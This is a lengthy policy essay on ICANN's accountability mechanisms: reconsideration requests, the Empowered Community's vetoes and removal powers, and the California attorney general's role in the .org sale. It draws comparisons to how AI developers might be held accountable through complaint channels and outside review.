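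Doytchin Spiridonov, who works for a Bulgarian registrar, filed the first request by early June. ICANN asked him what he stood to lose, and he replied with a list of domain names and their expiry dates (Spiridonov, 2026). On 28 July ICANN approved Verisign's plan anyway, noting in its letter that the request was pending (ICANN, 2026). ICANN was more cautious in 2019, when it put Amazon's application for .amazon on hold after Colombia filed a request (Murphy, 2019, *amazon frozen AGAIN as endless government games continue*).

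By September, Spiridonov's request was heading for rejection. The committee and the ombudsman pointed out that ICANN had known about the 22,000 names when it approved the plan. Other customers then filed their own requests. Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's security committee, argued that reselling old names was a security risk. Neil Fraser, a software developer, explained that whoever bought his surname under .name could recreate the email address he had used for 25 years and get into his bank and tax accounts. Murphy (2026), in *“Time to lawyer up…” Anger grows over Verisign’s .name bloodbath*, still expected ICANN to resist, because such requests almost never succeed.

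On 5 November Verisign withdrew the plan. It will keep existing names and email addresses working as long as at least one registrar still offers them, and will seek permission only to stop new registrations, according to CircleID's *Verisign Reverses Plan to Eliminate Existing .name Domains and Email Services*. ICANN then declared its July approvals void. The requests were still undecided, the German newsletter Domain Brief reported in *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen*.

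It is hard to say how much the requests contributed, because the campaigners also hired lawyers, collected letters of support and sent someone to Bali to make their case to ICANN in person. Fraser (2026), in *name Grandfathered*, called the campaign "a long and expensive battle". The requests probably helped by putting specific, signed objections on ICANN's website, where Verisign and the board could not easily overlook them. But Verisign made the decision that saved the names. If it had not backed down, a request filed in mid-October might have waited until late February 2027 for a ruling, about two weeks after the services were due to end.

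### Do ICANN's lawyers fight to win?

In May 2024 members of the GNSO Council, which manages policymaking for generic domains, complained that ICANN's lawyers too often try to "win" against a requester instead of solving the problem.

The Intellectual Property Constituency (2023), which represents trademark interests within ICANN, challenged two board resolutions that would stop applicants to a new grant programme from using ICANN's accountability mechanisms. The committee dismissed the request, mainly because the group was only speculating about future harm. In a letter, *Concerns Regarding the Board’s Summary Dismissal of the IPC’s Request for Reconsideration* (2024), the GNSO Council objected that the 30-day filing period had ended before anyone could apply for a grant, so if only harmed applicants could complain, nobody could have done so in time.

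The council is right about this. The committee could also have found harm to a procedural right. One of the group's representatives argued that the board had excluded the council and its constituencies from a decision they had a right to take part in. In the Namecheap case, an independent panel had accepted that this kind of harm can be enough for standing.

Four of the ten dismissed requests fell outside the scope of the process, which partly supports ICANN's defenders. Even a sympathetic lawyer could not have given the GoDaddy customer what he wanted. But five other dismissals concerned harm, including that of Michael Palage, who objected in 2022 that ICANN had blacked out parts of its published resolutions on computing contracts. ICANN had a plausible reason, since it was still negotiating. However, the committee dismissed his request because he had not shown that the redactions affected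 him personally. By that standard, almost nobody could challenge excessive secrecy, because it usually harms the public in general.

Another defence of reconsideration is that it is cheap. ICANN generally pays to review a request, and people use the process for small problems that they could never take to independent review. It becomes expensive when a requester needs lawyers to match ICANN's, as the .name campaigners found.

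The best argument for reconsideration is that it creates a public record. Pelts lost, but anyone can read what he asked for and why the board refused. Requesters can also ask for a recording and transcript of the board's discussion. The public learns much less when the committee dismisses a request at the outset, because the committee then doesn't have to say whether ICANN broke its rules.

### Complaint channels at AI companies

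The nearest equivalents at AI developers are procedures for employees. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them report the officer's own conduct to the board. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI refers employees to its Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate possible violations.

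The California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks also requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on the most serious risks. The developer must update an employee who makes a report every month on its investigation and inform its directors at least every quarter.

An employee may know that a test was badly run or that a safeguard was switched off, which no outsider could discover from public documents. The internal channels are better in this respect than anything ICANN's requesters have. But each company investigates itself, as ICANN does, and neither promises in these documents to publish complaints or its answers to them. The public usually learns of a breach only if the company discloses it, as Anthropic did with its late round of tests.

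### What a request from outside would add

A process open to outsiders would mainly add a duty to answer. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project could have quoted OpenAI's table of safeguards and asked the board to explain why the release complied with it. OpenAI did give Fortune its interpretation, but it didn't have to, and it later stayed silent when asked whether the models in the Hugging Face breach were Critical. If OpenAI had ignored a formal request, anyone could have seen that it had breached its duty to answer.

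A developer would have to drop ICANN's requirement that requesters show harm, because the Midas Project could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had harmed it. The developer could instead require each requester to cite a sentence in the safety framework and a specific act that appears to contradict it. That test would still have excluded the GoDaddy request, but it would allow complaints like Palage's about redactions if the framework limits what the company may redact. Anthropic now has to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports, so outsiders would at least know what to ask about.

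The number of requests could be a serious problem for an AI developer. ICANN receives only a few in most years, but a popular AI company has far more users, and a chatbot can draft a request in seconds. The man who wanted to run .com attached a 25-page analysis that Murphy suspected ChatGPT had written, and ICANN still had to prepare a response. A developer could answer similar requests together, as ICANN planned to do with the nine about .name.

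The process would also have to be much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to go from pausing some of its work on Astra to judging the model safe enough to release. ICANN allows more time than that just for filing a request. ICANN has an urgent procedure, in which the committee decides within two business days whether to speed up a case, but the committee refused to do so in all three cases whose results appear in ICANN's reports.

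An AI developer's directors might reject every request for reconsideration, and ICANN's board rejects most of the ones it receives. But a requester who loses at ICANN can then seek independent review, as Namecheap and the .hotel applicants did, and use the board's written reasons as evidence there. Reconsideration at an AI developer would be much weaker without a similar independent review to follow it.

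## Can ICANN's community overrule or remove its board?

ICANN's community has the legal power to cancel certain board decisions and to remove any director except the president. By mid-2026 it had never cancelled a decision, and nobody appeared to have tried to remove a director. The clearest case of the community changing the board's mind was in 2024, when the board dropped a plan to limit access to independent review because it expected the community to refuse consent.

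### An association of five

As ICANN's sole designator, the Empowered Community has the legal power to appoint and remove directors. It can also sue ICANN, which has promised not to dispute the Community's legal capacity to do so. But the Community can't own property, hire staff or act outside its listed powers, according to BTW Media.

The association consists of five constituencies, the decisional participants:

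- the Address Supporting Organization, for the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for the managers of country-code domains;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, or GNSO, for the companies that run and sell generic domains, other businesses, and noncommercial users;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, or ALAC, for ordinary internet users;
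- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments.

Each constituency has one vote and its own way of deciding how to use it. The addressing organisation acts only if all five members of its executive council agree, according to *ICANN Empowered Community*, a guide from the NRO, the regional registries' joint body. The GNSO's council normally needs a majority in each of its two houses. One house represents the companies that have contracts with ICANN to run or sell domains, and the other represents everyone else.

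Five representatives, one from each constituency, form the Empowered Community Administration. They pass on notices and count votes, and they must follow their constituencies' instructions. At a public forum in June 2026, Alejandra Reynoso, who represents the country-code managers, said that the Administration makes no decisions and only handles the paperwork (ICANN, 2026).

The NRO guide lists nine powers:

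1. Reject ICANN's budgets, operating plans and strategic plans, and the separate budget for the central technical records that ICANN keeps.
2. Reject changes to ordinary bylaws.
3. Reject certain governance decisions about Public Technical Identifiers, the ICANN affiliate that maintains those records.
4. Approve or refuse changes to the fundamental bylaws and the articles of incorporation, and major sales of assets.
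5. Recall the entire board.
6. Appoint and remove individual directors, other than the president.
7. Make the board look again at recommendations it has rejected from reviews of the technical functions.
8. Start a reconsideration request, a mediation or an independent review.
9. Inspect ICANN's records and have it investigated.

The association's power to appoint directors is largely a formality, because a Nominating Committee and four of the constituencies choose them and the association gives those choices legal effect.

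These powers are stronger than an independent review in one respect, because they don't leave the next decision to the board. A valid community veto cancels a bylaw change, and a valid removal notice ends a director's term.

However, the list leaves out most of what ICANN does. The community can't propose a bylaw amendment, write ordinary policy or change a contract. People who objected when ICANN ended the .org price limits in 2019 could not have asked for a veto, because contract renewals are not on the list.

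### How a veto works

Suppose the board approves a change to an ordinary bylaw and some users dislike it. ICANN notifies the community, and a veto then has to pass through four stages:

1. For 21 days, an individual can petition one of the constituencies. The constituency must accept the petition before the 21 days run out.
2. The constituency has seven more days to find at least one other that will support the petition. If it can't, the process ends and the bylaw change stands.
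3. A public forum takes place within the next 21 days. People discuss the change there but decide nothing.
4. The five constituencies have a final 21 days to support the veto, object to it or abstain. Silence counts as abstention.

The whole process can take 70 days, but each stage is short for organisations run largely by volunteers. ICANN's *Empowered Community*, a guide for country-code managers, tells their council to decide by the 14th day of the last stage, so that its members have a week to overturn the decision.

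The first stage is also not fully open, because each constituency decides whose petitions it will accept. The country-code managers accept them only from people and groups connected with country-code domains. A petition against a budget or plan must be based on a significant issue that someone raised during the public comment period.

Usually, nobody petitions to reject a board decision. In September 2023, for example, ICANN gave notice of bylaw changes affecting its Nominating Committee, and nobody filed a petition within the 21 days allowed (Empowered Community Administration, *Rejection Process Termination Notice*, 2023).

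The table shows how much support the main powers need. The middle column includes the constituency that brings the petition.

| Power | To hold a forum | To win the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | 2 constituencies | 4, with at most 1 objecting |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 2 constituencies | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
| Approve a fundamental bylaw change | No petition needed | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
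| Start a reconsideration request or independent review | 2 constituencies | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | 2 constituencies | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
| Remove a director chosen by a constituency | A majority of that constituency | Three-quarters of that constituency |
| Recall the whole board | 3 constituencies | 4, with at most 1 objecting |

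For ordinary bylaw changes, an ICANN overview (2017) lists the final threshold as four, but the guide for country-code managers and BTW Media both list it as three.

To avoid a conflict of interest, the governments' committee can't vote on a challenge to a board action based on the committee's own consensus advice, and the voting thresholds change accordingly. If a bylaw change carries out a policy that a supporting organisation has already developed, that organisation can block a veto of the change by withholding its support. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 04* (2016) set out the second rule in the original design.

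When the community can veto a board decision, a constituency that does nothing helps the board, because the decision stands unless enough constituencies oppose it. Changing a fundamental bylaw requires three constituencies to approve, so inaction there works against the board. This difference does much to explain when the community has prevailed.

### Three ways to remove directors

The procedure for removing a director depends on who chose the director. For a director chosen by the Nominating Committee, it resembles the veto procedure. Someone petitions a constituency, a second constituency must back the petition, and after a forum at least three constituencies must vote for removal.

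A director chosen by a constituency answers mainly to that constituency. Before the constituency accepts a petition to remove the director, it must invite the director and the board's chair to talk. Under the country-code managers' rules, which the ccNSO (2026) revised in May, an official checks the petition and then arranges a meeting between the director and the petitioners. A forum and a public comment period follow, and removal requires a three-quarters majority within the constituency. If the vote fails, the constituency generally can't try again during that director's term.

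Each house of the GNSO controls one seat on the board. Removing the director in the contracted companies' seat takes three-quarters of that house's votes (GNSO Council, 2025), currently six of seven. The other four constituencies have no say, even if all of them have lost confidence in the director.

Recalling the whole board is hardest. After one constituency accepts the petition, two others must join within seven days, and four must support the recall in the final vote. Some constituencies also set themselves stricter voting rules. The GNSO's *Guidelines & Motion Templates* (2019), a draft, requires either two-thirds of each house or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other. If the GNSO council hasn't decided by the 20th day, the petition counts as rejected. The country-code council needs more than two-thirds. The president keeps the job even if a recall succeeds.

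Nobody appears to have tried any of these routes. In *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, Murphy (2025) described a petition of June 2025 as the first attempt by any community group to use the Empowered Community's powers over ICANN. He evidently did not count an earlier request by the addressing organisation to inspect records about the proposed sale of .org's operator, but he is very unlikely to have missed a removal petition. BTW Media's account, which runs to July 2026, adds only one more contested petition, which concerned a bylaw. A constituency may have received a removal petition and rejected it at once, but if it had accepted one, the other constituencies would have received formal notices.

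### The amendment the board withdrew

ICANN had about $220 million from auctions of top-level domains and planned to award it as grants. The community wanted the money to go to good causes rather than legal fees, so it recommended a narrow bylaw amendment to keep disputes over grants out of ICANN's reconsideration and independent review processes.

The board first agreed to this, then decided instead to put a clause in the grant programme's terms that barred applicants from appealing. After protests, it returned to the idea of an amendment, but its new text went much further and would have created a procedure for exempting other programmes from both mechanisms in future. Domain Incite reported that ALAC supported the text but every other community group thought it was too broad.

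Because both mechanisms belong to the fundamental bylaws, the board needed three constituencies to support the change but could count on only one. On 20 May 2024 Becky Burr, a director, told the GNSO Council that the text was "not going to pass the Empowered Community" and that the board would have to revisit it. In August ICANN published a version that covered only decisions on grant applications. The board approved the amendments in November, according to a notice relayed by the NRO (2024). The exclusion is now in the bylaws, which means the community consented.

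This is the best evidence that the community's powers work. Burr, a director, said openly that the board was changing course because it could not get the community's consent, and nobody had to file a petition or hire a lawyer. But the board may return to the subject. Burr also said that the current wording let almost any disappointed bidder start an independent review, and that ICANN would eventually have to look at this more broadly.

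### A postponed review

ICANN's bylaws require a community-led review of its accountability and transparency every five years. The third review began at the end of 2018 and its report came out in 2020, but ICANN still hadn't finished carrying out the recommendations in 2025. In April 2024 the board postponed the fourth review by a year. On 19 May 2025 it postponed the review again, this time indefinitely, so that ICANN could first rethink its whole system of reviews.

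ALAC objected that the board was breaking the bylaws and taking over the community's job. The community's veto covers budgets, plans and bylaw changes, so it could not be used against a postponement. On 19 June ALAC petitioned for a community reconsideration request, which would only have asked the board to reconsider its decision. The other constituencies had 21 days to respond, and ALAC needed support from just one of them for the petition to reach a forum.

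In a letter of 9 July, the country-code managers refused to support the request. Reynoso (2025), in *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request*, agreed that the reviews had a worsening problem, with new ones often beginning before ICANN had dealt with the results of the last. But her council thought another review would add to the backlog and that the community should stop and redesign the system first.

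The GNSO was divided, according to the email thread *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration* (Payne, 2025). Its trademark lawyers' group wanted to support ALAC because ICANN could not "ignore its bylaws for the sake of convenience". The noncommercial users' group preferred a bylaw amendment that would suspend all the reviews for a fixed period while the community redesigned them. If the work ran late, the old obligations would return. The registrars thought a petition premature. Paul McGrady, a council member, asked whether anybody else felt "blindsided", because he believed the constituencies' leaders had just agreed in Prague to seek an amendment.

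The thread also shows that the council's next regular meeting was on 10 July, about 18 hours before the deadline, and that by 2 July it was already too late to submit documents for it in the ordinary way. A holiday weekend in the United States would have made a special meeting difficult. ICANN's *Summary Report for GNSO Council 10 July 2025 meeting* (2025) records that the council discussed the petition at the 10 July meeting and declined to support it.

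Neither governments nor the addressing organisation supported the petition. On 11 July the Administration drew up the *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice*, which certified that the petition had failed (Empowered Community Administration, 2025). The five names at the bottom included Jonathan Zuck, ALAC's chair, who had sent the petition.

### ALAC's veto attempt

On 3 May 2026 the board approved an ordinary bylaw amendment that made the delay lawful by suspending three overdue reviews of accountability, security and the directory of domain registrations. The suspension would last 12 months, and ICANN could extend it once, to a maximum of 24. If ICANN still had no new system after that, the reviews would have to restart in a set order.

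This time ALAC could ask for a veto. ALAC calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might not start for 27 months and would probably take another year. The review's recommendations would then arrive in September 2029 at the earliest, more than nine years after the previous ones. ALAC also accused ICANN of prioritizing new top-level domains, which bring in money, over the reviews its bylaws require.

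Its main objection was that the board had missed its deadlines and was now rewriting them. In a letter inviting the others to join, Zuck (2026) suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". An open breach does at least leave the original promise in place, so people can still point to it. Anthropic, too, relaxed a testing deadline in 2024 after missing it. But ICANN's board could not make its change alone. It took public comments for two months and then had to wait to see whether the community would veto the result.

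ALAC filed on 1 June, the last day of the petition period, which left the others only seven days. The GNSO Council held a special meeting on Sunday 7 June and voted 20 to 0 against joining (GNSO Council, 2026, motion record). According to the minutes (GNSO Council, 2026), the companies that run generic domains had supported the amendment from the start. The internet providers' group pointed out that the team redesigning the reviews was halfway through its work, and worried about undermining it. The registrars hadn't had time to form an official position.

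The trademark lawyers' group, ALAC's ally a year earlier, changed sides. Most of its members who expressed a view thought that the amendment replaced an open-ended breach with a time limit, and that a veto might delay the reviews even longer. Their reasoning is in an email that ALAC's liaison to the council, Chew (2026), forwarded in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*.

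The country-code managers refused on the same day (Reynoso, 2026). Valdez (2026) reported that the addressing organisation asked its regional communities for their views and received none in favour. Governments did not join either, and the Administration ended the process on 9 June.

ALAC complained in its 2026 petition that the other constituencies had dismissed its first one "without explanation". That is unfair to the country-code managers, who had explained their decision in writing although the rules didn't require it. The second petition did badly because by June 2026 ALAC was asking the GNSO to veto something close to the GNSO's own proposal. In 2025 the GNSO Council had asked for an amendment that suspended the reviews for a limited time and then restored the obligations, and the board's amendment did roughly that.

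### A routine approval

At the meeting where it approved the suspension, the board also approved two sets of changes to the fundamental bylaws. One let members of the committee that monitors ICANN's technical naming work send alternates, and had the community review that committee every five years instead of every three. The other measured the five-year interval for a related review from the previous review's final report rather than from that review's start.

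The community discussed these changes at a forum in Seville on 11 June, two days after ALAC's veto attempt ended. Apart from the organisers and the board's chair, two people spoke. One of them, Avri Doria, mentioned having been part of several unsuccessful appeals to the Empowered Community but was glad that the mechanism existed. On 3 July the Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (Empowered Community Administration, 2026) certified that four constituencies had approved the changes. The governments' committee abstained.

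Approvals like this one have gone smoothly because the board usually consults widely before it asks for consent. The first such forum, in June 2017, discussed a plan to give reconsideration requests to a new board committee, according to Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017). These approvals were more than a formality because none of the changes could have taken effect without the community's consent, which the 2024 amendment did not get.

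### A deterrent, or too hard to use?

The community's powers may work even if nobody uses them, because a board that knows it can lose a vote has reason to compromise first. Before the transition, the US government hoped that the community would rarely, if ever, need its strongest powers. On this view, the lack of removals since 2016 is a good sign.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an unused power deters the board or has no effect. BTW Media makes this point and doesn't choose between the two explanations. The 2024 case is evidence for deterrence, because Burr gave the reason for the board's retreat, but she was talking about the power to refuse consent. No director has made a comparable statement about vetoes or removal. The board has less reason to worry about either, because its opponents have to do all the organising.

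ALAC's two defeats are weak evidence for the opposite view, that the thresholds are so high that the powers are useless. Both petitions failed because ALAC could not find a single supporter, so neither reached the stage that requires three or four constituencies. A rule that let one constituency cancel a board decision against the wishes of the rest would not be an improvement.

The short deadlines are a better target. In 2026 a council representing thousands of companies and organisations had a week to consult them, and its chair, Susan Payne, suggested discussing the timetable later. More time probably wouldn't have changed the 20 to 0 vote. It might have mattered in 2025, when opinion was more evenly divided and the proposed amendment did not yet exist. ALAC could also have helped itself in 2026 by filing sooner.

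BTW Media proposes holding a public discussion before the second constituency has to commit, or allowing more time for complex amendments, without changing the final thresholds. This seems sensible, because petitioners must currently win a second constituency's support before they have a forum in which to argue for it.

The two petitions show that outsiders who had relied on the five-year promise had no vote on whether to release ICANN from it, and a longer deadline would not fix that. By 2025 ICANN was plainly late with a review that its bylaws required, and even groups that opposed ALAC wanted it back in compliance. The constituencies chose to change the rule instead of enforcing it. They may have been right, because they do most of the work on these reviews and knew how badly the system was functioning.

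The community would probably remove the board only for something much worse than a late review. Address registries, governments and trademark lawyers might unite within a week against a board that stole the auction money or ignored a court order, but they are unlikely to unite against one that gradually lets its obligations slip for reasons many people find understandable.

### Whose community is it?

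Another objection is that the community is not independent of the industry it helps to oversee. Companies that run and sell generic domains pay most of ICANN's fees, and their house has half of the GNSO's voting power. The GNSO needs a majority in each house to support a petition, so four of the seven votes in the companies' house can block its support even if all 13 votes in the other house are in favour.

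How much this matters depends on the decision. Three other constituencies can veto an ordinary bylaw change without the GNSO, unless the change carries out a policy the GNSO developed, in which case the veto needs the GNSO's support. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board takes four constituencies, so without the GNSO all the others would have to agree. If the governments' committee abstained, as it did in July 2026, the GNSO's support would become essential, and four votes in the companies' house could prevent a recall.

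Defenders of the thresholds reply that they prevent capture. An industry that dominated one constituency still could not remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee, cancel a budget or recall the board, because it would have to win over address registries, users or governments, whose interests are quite different. This is a good answer to the fear that companies might use the community's powers to bully the board. But high thresholds also make it easier for a well-placed group to block action, so companies could use them to protect a board that favours them.

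Others besides the contracted companies are in that position. Any one member of the addressing organisation's executive council can withhold the organisation's support, because all five have to agree. The companies also did not decide either of the real tests. In 2025 the noncommercial users joined the registrars in opposing ALAC's petition, and in 2026 no member of either house voted for it. The objection will be easier to judge if the community ever faces a board decision that benefits the companies at everyone else's expense.

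## How much does ICANN's accountability still depend on the state?

On 30 April 2020 ICANN's board refused to let a private equity firm buy the operator of .org. More than 25,000 people had signed a letter against the sale, and one of the Empowered Community's five constituencies had tried to use the Community's powers. But the refusal came two weeks after California's attorney general had urged ICANN to block the deal. This is the clearest case since 2016 of a government stepping in, and it casts doubt on the idea that ICANN is accountable without a state.

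### The bid for .org

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, won a competition in 2002 to run .org. It created another nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to do the work. By 2020 the domain had more than 10.5 million names. PIR took in nearly $95 million in 2018 and passed more than $48 million of it to the Internet Society.

In September 2019 Ethos Capital, a recently formed private equity firm, made an unsolicited bid for PIR. The Internet Society's trustees approved it unanimously, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. The price was $1.135 billion, and PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. The parties announced the deal on 13 November, less than five months after ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices.

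PIR's contract required it to get ICANN's written consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. Digital Watch's *PIR asks ICANN to review .org sale until end of February* reported PIR's view that ICANN could consider only whether .org would remain secure, reliable and stable, not the change to a for-profit company. That reading would have left ICANN few grounds for refusing. ICANN thought the contract let it weigh all the circumstances, including the public interest.

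Opponents feared higher prices and censorship of campaigning groups. The Noncommercial Stakeholders Group (2019), which represents nonprofit users within ICANN, pointed out that an organisation can't easily leave a domain name after years of using it for email, its website and fundraising. By March 2020, 839 organisations had signed the protest letter. Campaigners complained in CircleID's *NGO Community Urges ICANN to Exercise Independent Judgment* (2020) that ICANN had answered none of their questions at a public forum that month, though it later published some answers.

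PIR and Ethos offered to add binding commitments to the .org contract. The commitments would limit price increases until June 2027 and create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and user data.

### What the community could do

On 27 December 2019 the Address Supporting Organization (2019), the constituency for internet addresses, asked to inspect ICANN's records on how it would decide about the sale, explaining that it might need to use its community powers. A constituency can make such a request on its own.

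On 4 February, ICANN's general counsel refused the request for records about the .org sale. He wrote that the right of inspection covers only ICANN's accounts and the minutes of its board meetings, and that neither contained anything about the sale. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* noted that any member of the public has, in many ways, a broader right to ask ICANN for documents.

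Members of the users' constituency argued about the refusal in the mailing-list thread *Fwd* (Hilyard, 2020). Roberto Gaetano, a former ICANN director, found it ironic that the community had worked for years to replace US supervision, yet only a US court could force ICANN to disclose its discussions. Greg Shatan replied that the right of inspection had worked as intended. He said it was meant to give the constituencies the same access that members of a California nonprofit have by law, and that the request was too broad. Shatan was probably right about the bylaws, but on his reading the community still could not find out what it wanted to know, as Gaetano had complained.

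The community had no vote on the sale either. Domain Incite found four powers that might conceivably apply: removing individual directors, recalling the whole board, starting a reconsideration request or independent review, and suing to enforce the community's own rights. None could directly block ICANN's consent. If ICANN had consented, the parties might have completed the sale before three constituencies could agree to challenge the decision. An emergency panelist had already rejected Namecheap's request to stop work on the deal.

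### The attorney general's letter

California's attorney general supervises charitable corporations registered in the state, including ICANN. On 23 January 2020 the office sent ICANN a subpoena. It contained 35 questions, some about the earlier removal of price limits, according to The NonProfit Times' *California AG Questioning The Sale of .ORG*. The attorney general could therefore demand information about the sale of .ORG that the addressing organisation had failed to get.

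In mid-April, ICANN's board was about to decide whether to approve Ethos Capital's takeover of PIR, the .org registry. The attorney general, Xavier Becerra, then sent it a letter, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020). He quoted ICANN's articles of incorporation, which commit it to promoting the global public interest in a stable internet, and argued that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He noted that PIR would have to pay taxes and service a large loan, but Ethos had not said which new services would bring in the money. He added that little was known about Ethos or its investors, and that because the .org contract renews almost automatically, nonprofits would be stuck with the new owner if it ran .org badly.

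Becerra also criticised ICANN for removing price limits despite overwhelming opposition, and wrote of a growing concern that it no longer responded to its stakeholders. He promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and nonprofits.

ICANN postponed its decision to early May. Gizmodo's *Sale of .Org Registry to Private Equity Vampires Stalled* reports that sources told The Register the letter had unnerved ICANN.

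### Which pressure decided it?

The board gave its reasons in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020). It objected to replacing a nonprofit that had served .org well for nearly 20 years with a for-profit company that owed $360 million. It also noted that the loan would benefit the buyers and the Internet Society, not .org. Ethos had never run a domain registry. PIR had not fully identified the investors, and authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not yet approved its conversion.

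ICANN's board was also unimpressed by the Stewardship Council. PIR's own board would have to approve the council's members, so PIR's owners might end up controlling the council. ICANN would also have to enforce the new commitments, and it did not want to become the "backstop" for promises that PIR's nonprofit status had previously protected. The objection about control would also apply to a safety committee whose members need the approval of an AI developer's board.

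The board wrote that Attorney General Becerra's letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". This may be true, as the directors may already have been leaning towards refusal. ICANN had sent PIR three rounds of questions, starting in December, before Becerra himself wrote, and the directors had received about 30 briefings.

Still, the letter probably had more influence than the board admitted. The board was ready to decide when it received the letter, but it postponed the vote and refused consent two weeks later. Most of its reasons rested on facts it already had in mid-April. In the resolution, the board also mentioned the need to maintain "the stability and viability of ICANN as an entity" without saying what threatened them. The most obvious possible threat was a fight with ICANN's own regulator. Refusing consent could lead to a lawsuit from Ethos, but Domain Name Wire (2020)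 suggested that ICANN might have weighed that risk against a court fight with Becerra.

The letter also helped ICANN defend its refusal. ICANN's contract with PIR required a reasonable decision, and the board repeatedly cited the attorney general's views to show that refusing was reasonable. If Ethos had sued, ICANN could have pointed to a public official who had reached the same conclusion.

The protests also mattered, partly because they reached Becerra, who cited a letter from 824 nonprofits and the concerns of ALAC, ICANN's constituency for ordinary users. The community's opposition seems to have carried much more weight once an official with the power to sue took it up.

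ICANN's decision in March 2021 to let Ethos take over Donuts, which ran many other top-level domains, complicates this account. Domain Incite reported that ICANN's chair defended the approval in a reply to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Ethos's inexperience had apparently stopped being a serious obstacle within a year. But Donuts was already a for-profit company, so comparing the two decisions can't isolate the effect of Becerra's letter.

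Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent", and the Internet Society accused ICANN of acting as a regulator. Others feared that lobbyists would now go to the attorney general whenever they lost an argument within ICANN, according to Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. An opponent of the sale replied in CircleID's *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (2020) that ICANN could best protect its independence by taking its public-interest duties seriously enough that regulators had no reason to worry. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that a regulator is monitoring ICANN.

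The Internet Society and Ethos ended their agreement, and Public Interest Registry announced in *Continued Stability for .ORG* that it would not ask ICANN to reconsider.

### The state powers that remain

Becerra relied on laws that let the attorney general sue to make a charity follow its articles of incorporation and keep to its purposes. An independent review panel also judges ICANN against its articles, but an attorney general doesn't have to show personal harm and can demand evidence before bringing a case. However, nobody can require the attorney general to act, and an official elected by Californians may not prioritize the interests of internet users elsewhere. Because ICANN gave way in the .org dispute, no court had to decide how far these powers reach.

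ICANN could have had a different regulator. In a comment on Murphy's article, Antony Van Couvering recalled that an earlier plan for governing domain names would have put the headquarters in Switzerland. He argued that ICANN's founders chose California and that everyone who deals with it has to live with Californian law.

ICANN's accountability also depends on the state through the courts, which enforce ICANN's contracts with registries and can confirm independent review rulings. One court confirmed such a ruling for Namecheap but declined to order anything more.

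Competition law also applies to ICANN, but has constrained it less visibly. The company Name.space accused ICANN, its directors and industry insiders of conspiring against it. An appeal court held that the alleged facts were not enough to infer an anticompetitive agreement, Courthouse News reported. A competition authority would be better placed than a private company, because it could usually compel the parties to produce documents before alleging a conspiracy in court.

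Governments also influence ICANN from within through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which has more than 150 members. If no member formally objects to the committee's advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it and must then look for a solution both sides can accept.

This influence can cause unfairness. In 2013 the committee advised ICANN to stop DotConnectAfrica's application for .africa and gave no reasons. Its chair later described the approach as "creative ambiguity", which left things unclear to avoid conflict. The review panel found that ICANN should have investigated before accepting the advice, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021). So ICANN's private accountability mechanisms sometimes protect people against states, even though they depend on a state's courts.

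### The promise not to sue

In the 2012 round of new domains, every applicant had to release ICANN from legal claims and promise not to sue it, so applicants could challenge its decisions only through ICANN's own procedures. Courts might not have accepted this waiver, because California law voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, deliberate harm or violations of law. According to Domain Incite, DotConnectAfrica had some early success challenging the waiver, but the judge in Donuts' lawsuit over .web found an earlier ruling in DotConnectAfrica's case unpersuasive. Donuts wanted $22.5 million, roughly what it thought it would have received from a private auction, but the judge enforced the waiver without deciding whether ICANN had done anything wrong.

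A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2018 in *Ruby Glen, LLC v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (available on FindLaw). Ruby Glen was the Donuts company that had applied for .web. The court held that the waiver did not free ICANN from responsibility, because independent review was still available, and compared it to an agreement to arbitrate disputes. For the same reason, the judges did not consider the waiver too one-sided to enforce.

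The comparison is too generous to ICANN, because someone who agrees to ordinary arbitration can normally still win damages from the arbitrator for fraud or breach of contract. An independent review panel has no general power to award damages, so Donuts could have proved its case to a panel and still not received the $22.5 million. The ruling also does not bind later courts, because it was an unpublished memorandum.

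The California Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether the waiver was valid, because DotConnectAfrica had already relied on it to win seven procedural advantages from the review panel, including live witnesses and a freeze on .africa.

These cases give ICANN a strong reason to keep independent review. If it abolished the process or made it a sham, applicants could argue that the waiver left them with no remedy. An AI company that asked business customers to give up lawsuits would need to offer a credible alternative for the same reason. But it could not bind bystanders this way, because they have not signed a contract with it.

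### What stands behind AI developers?

At the end of 2026, AI developers face more specific public oversight in the European Union than ICANN has faced anywhere since 2016. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, regardless of what the companies have promised (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

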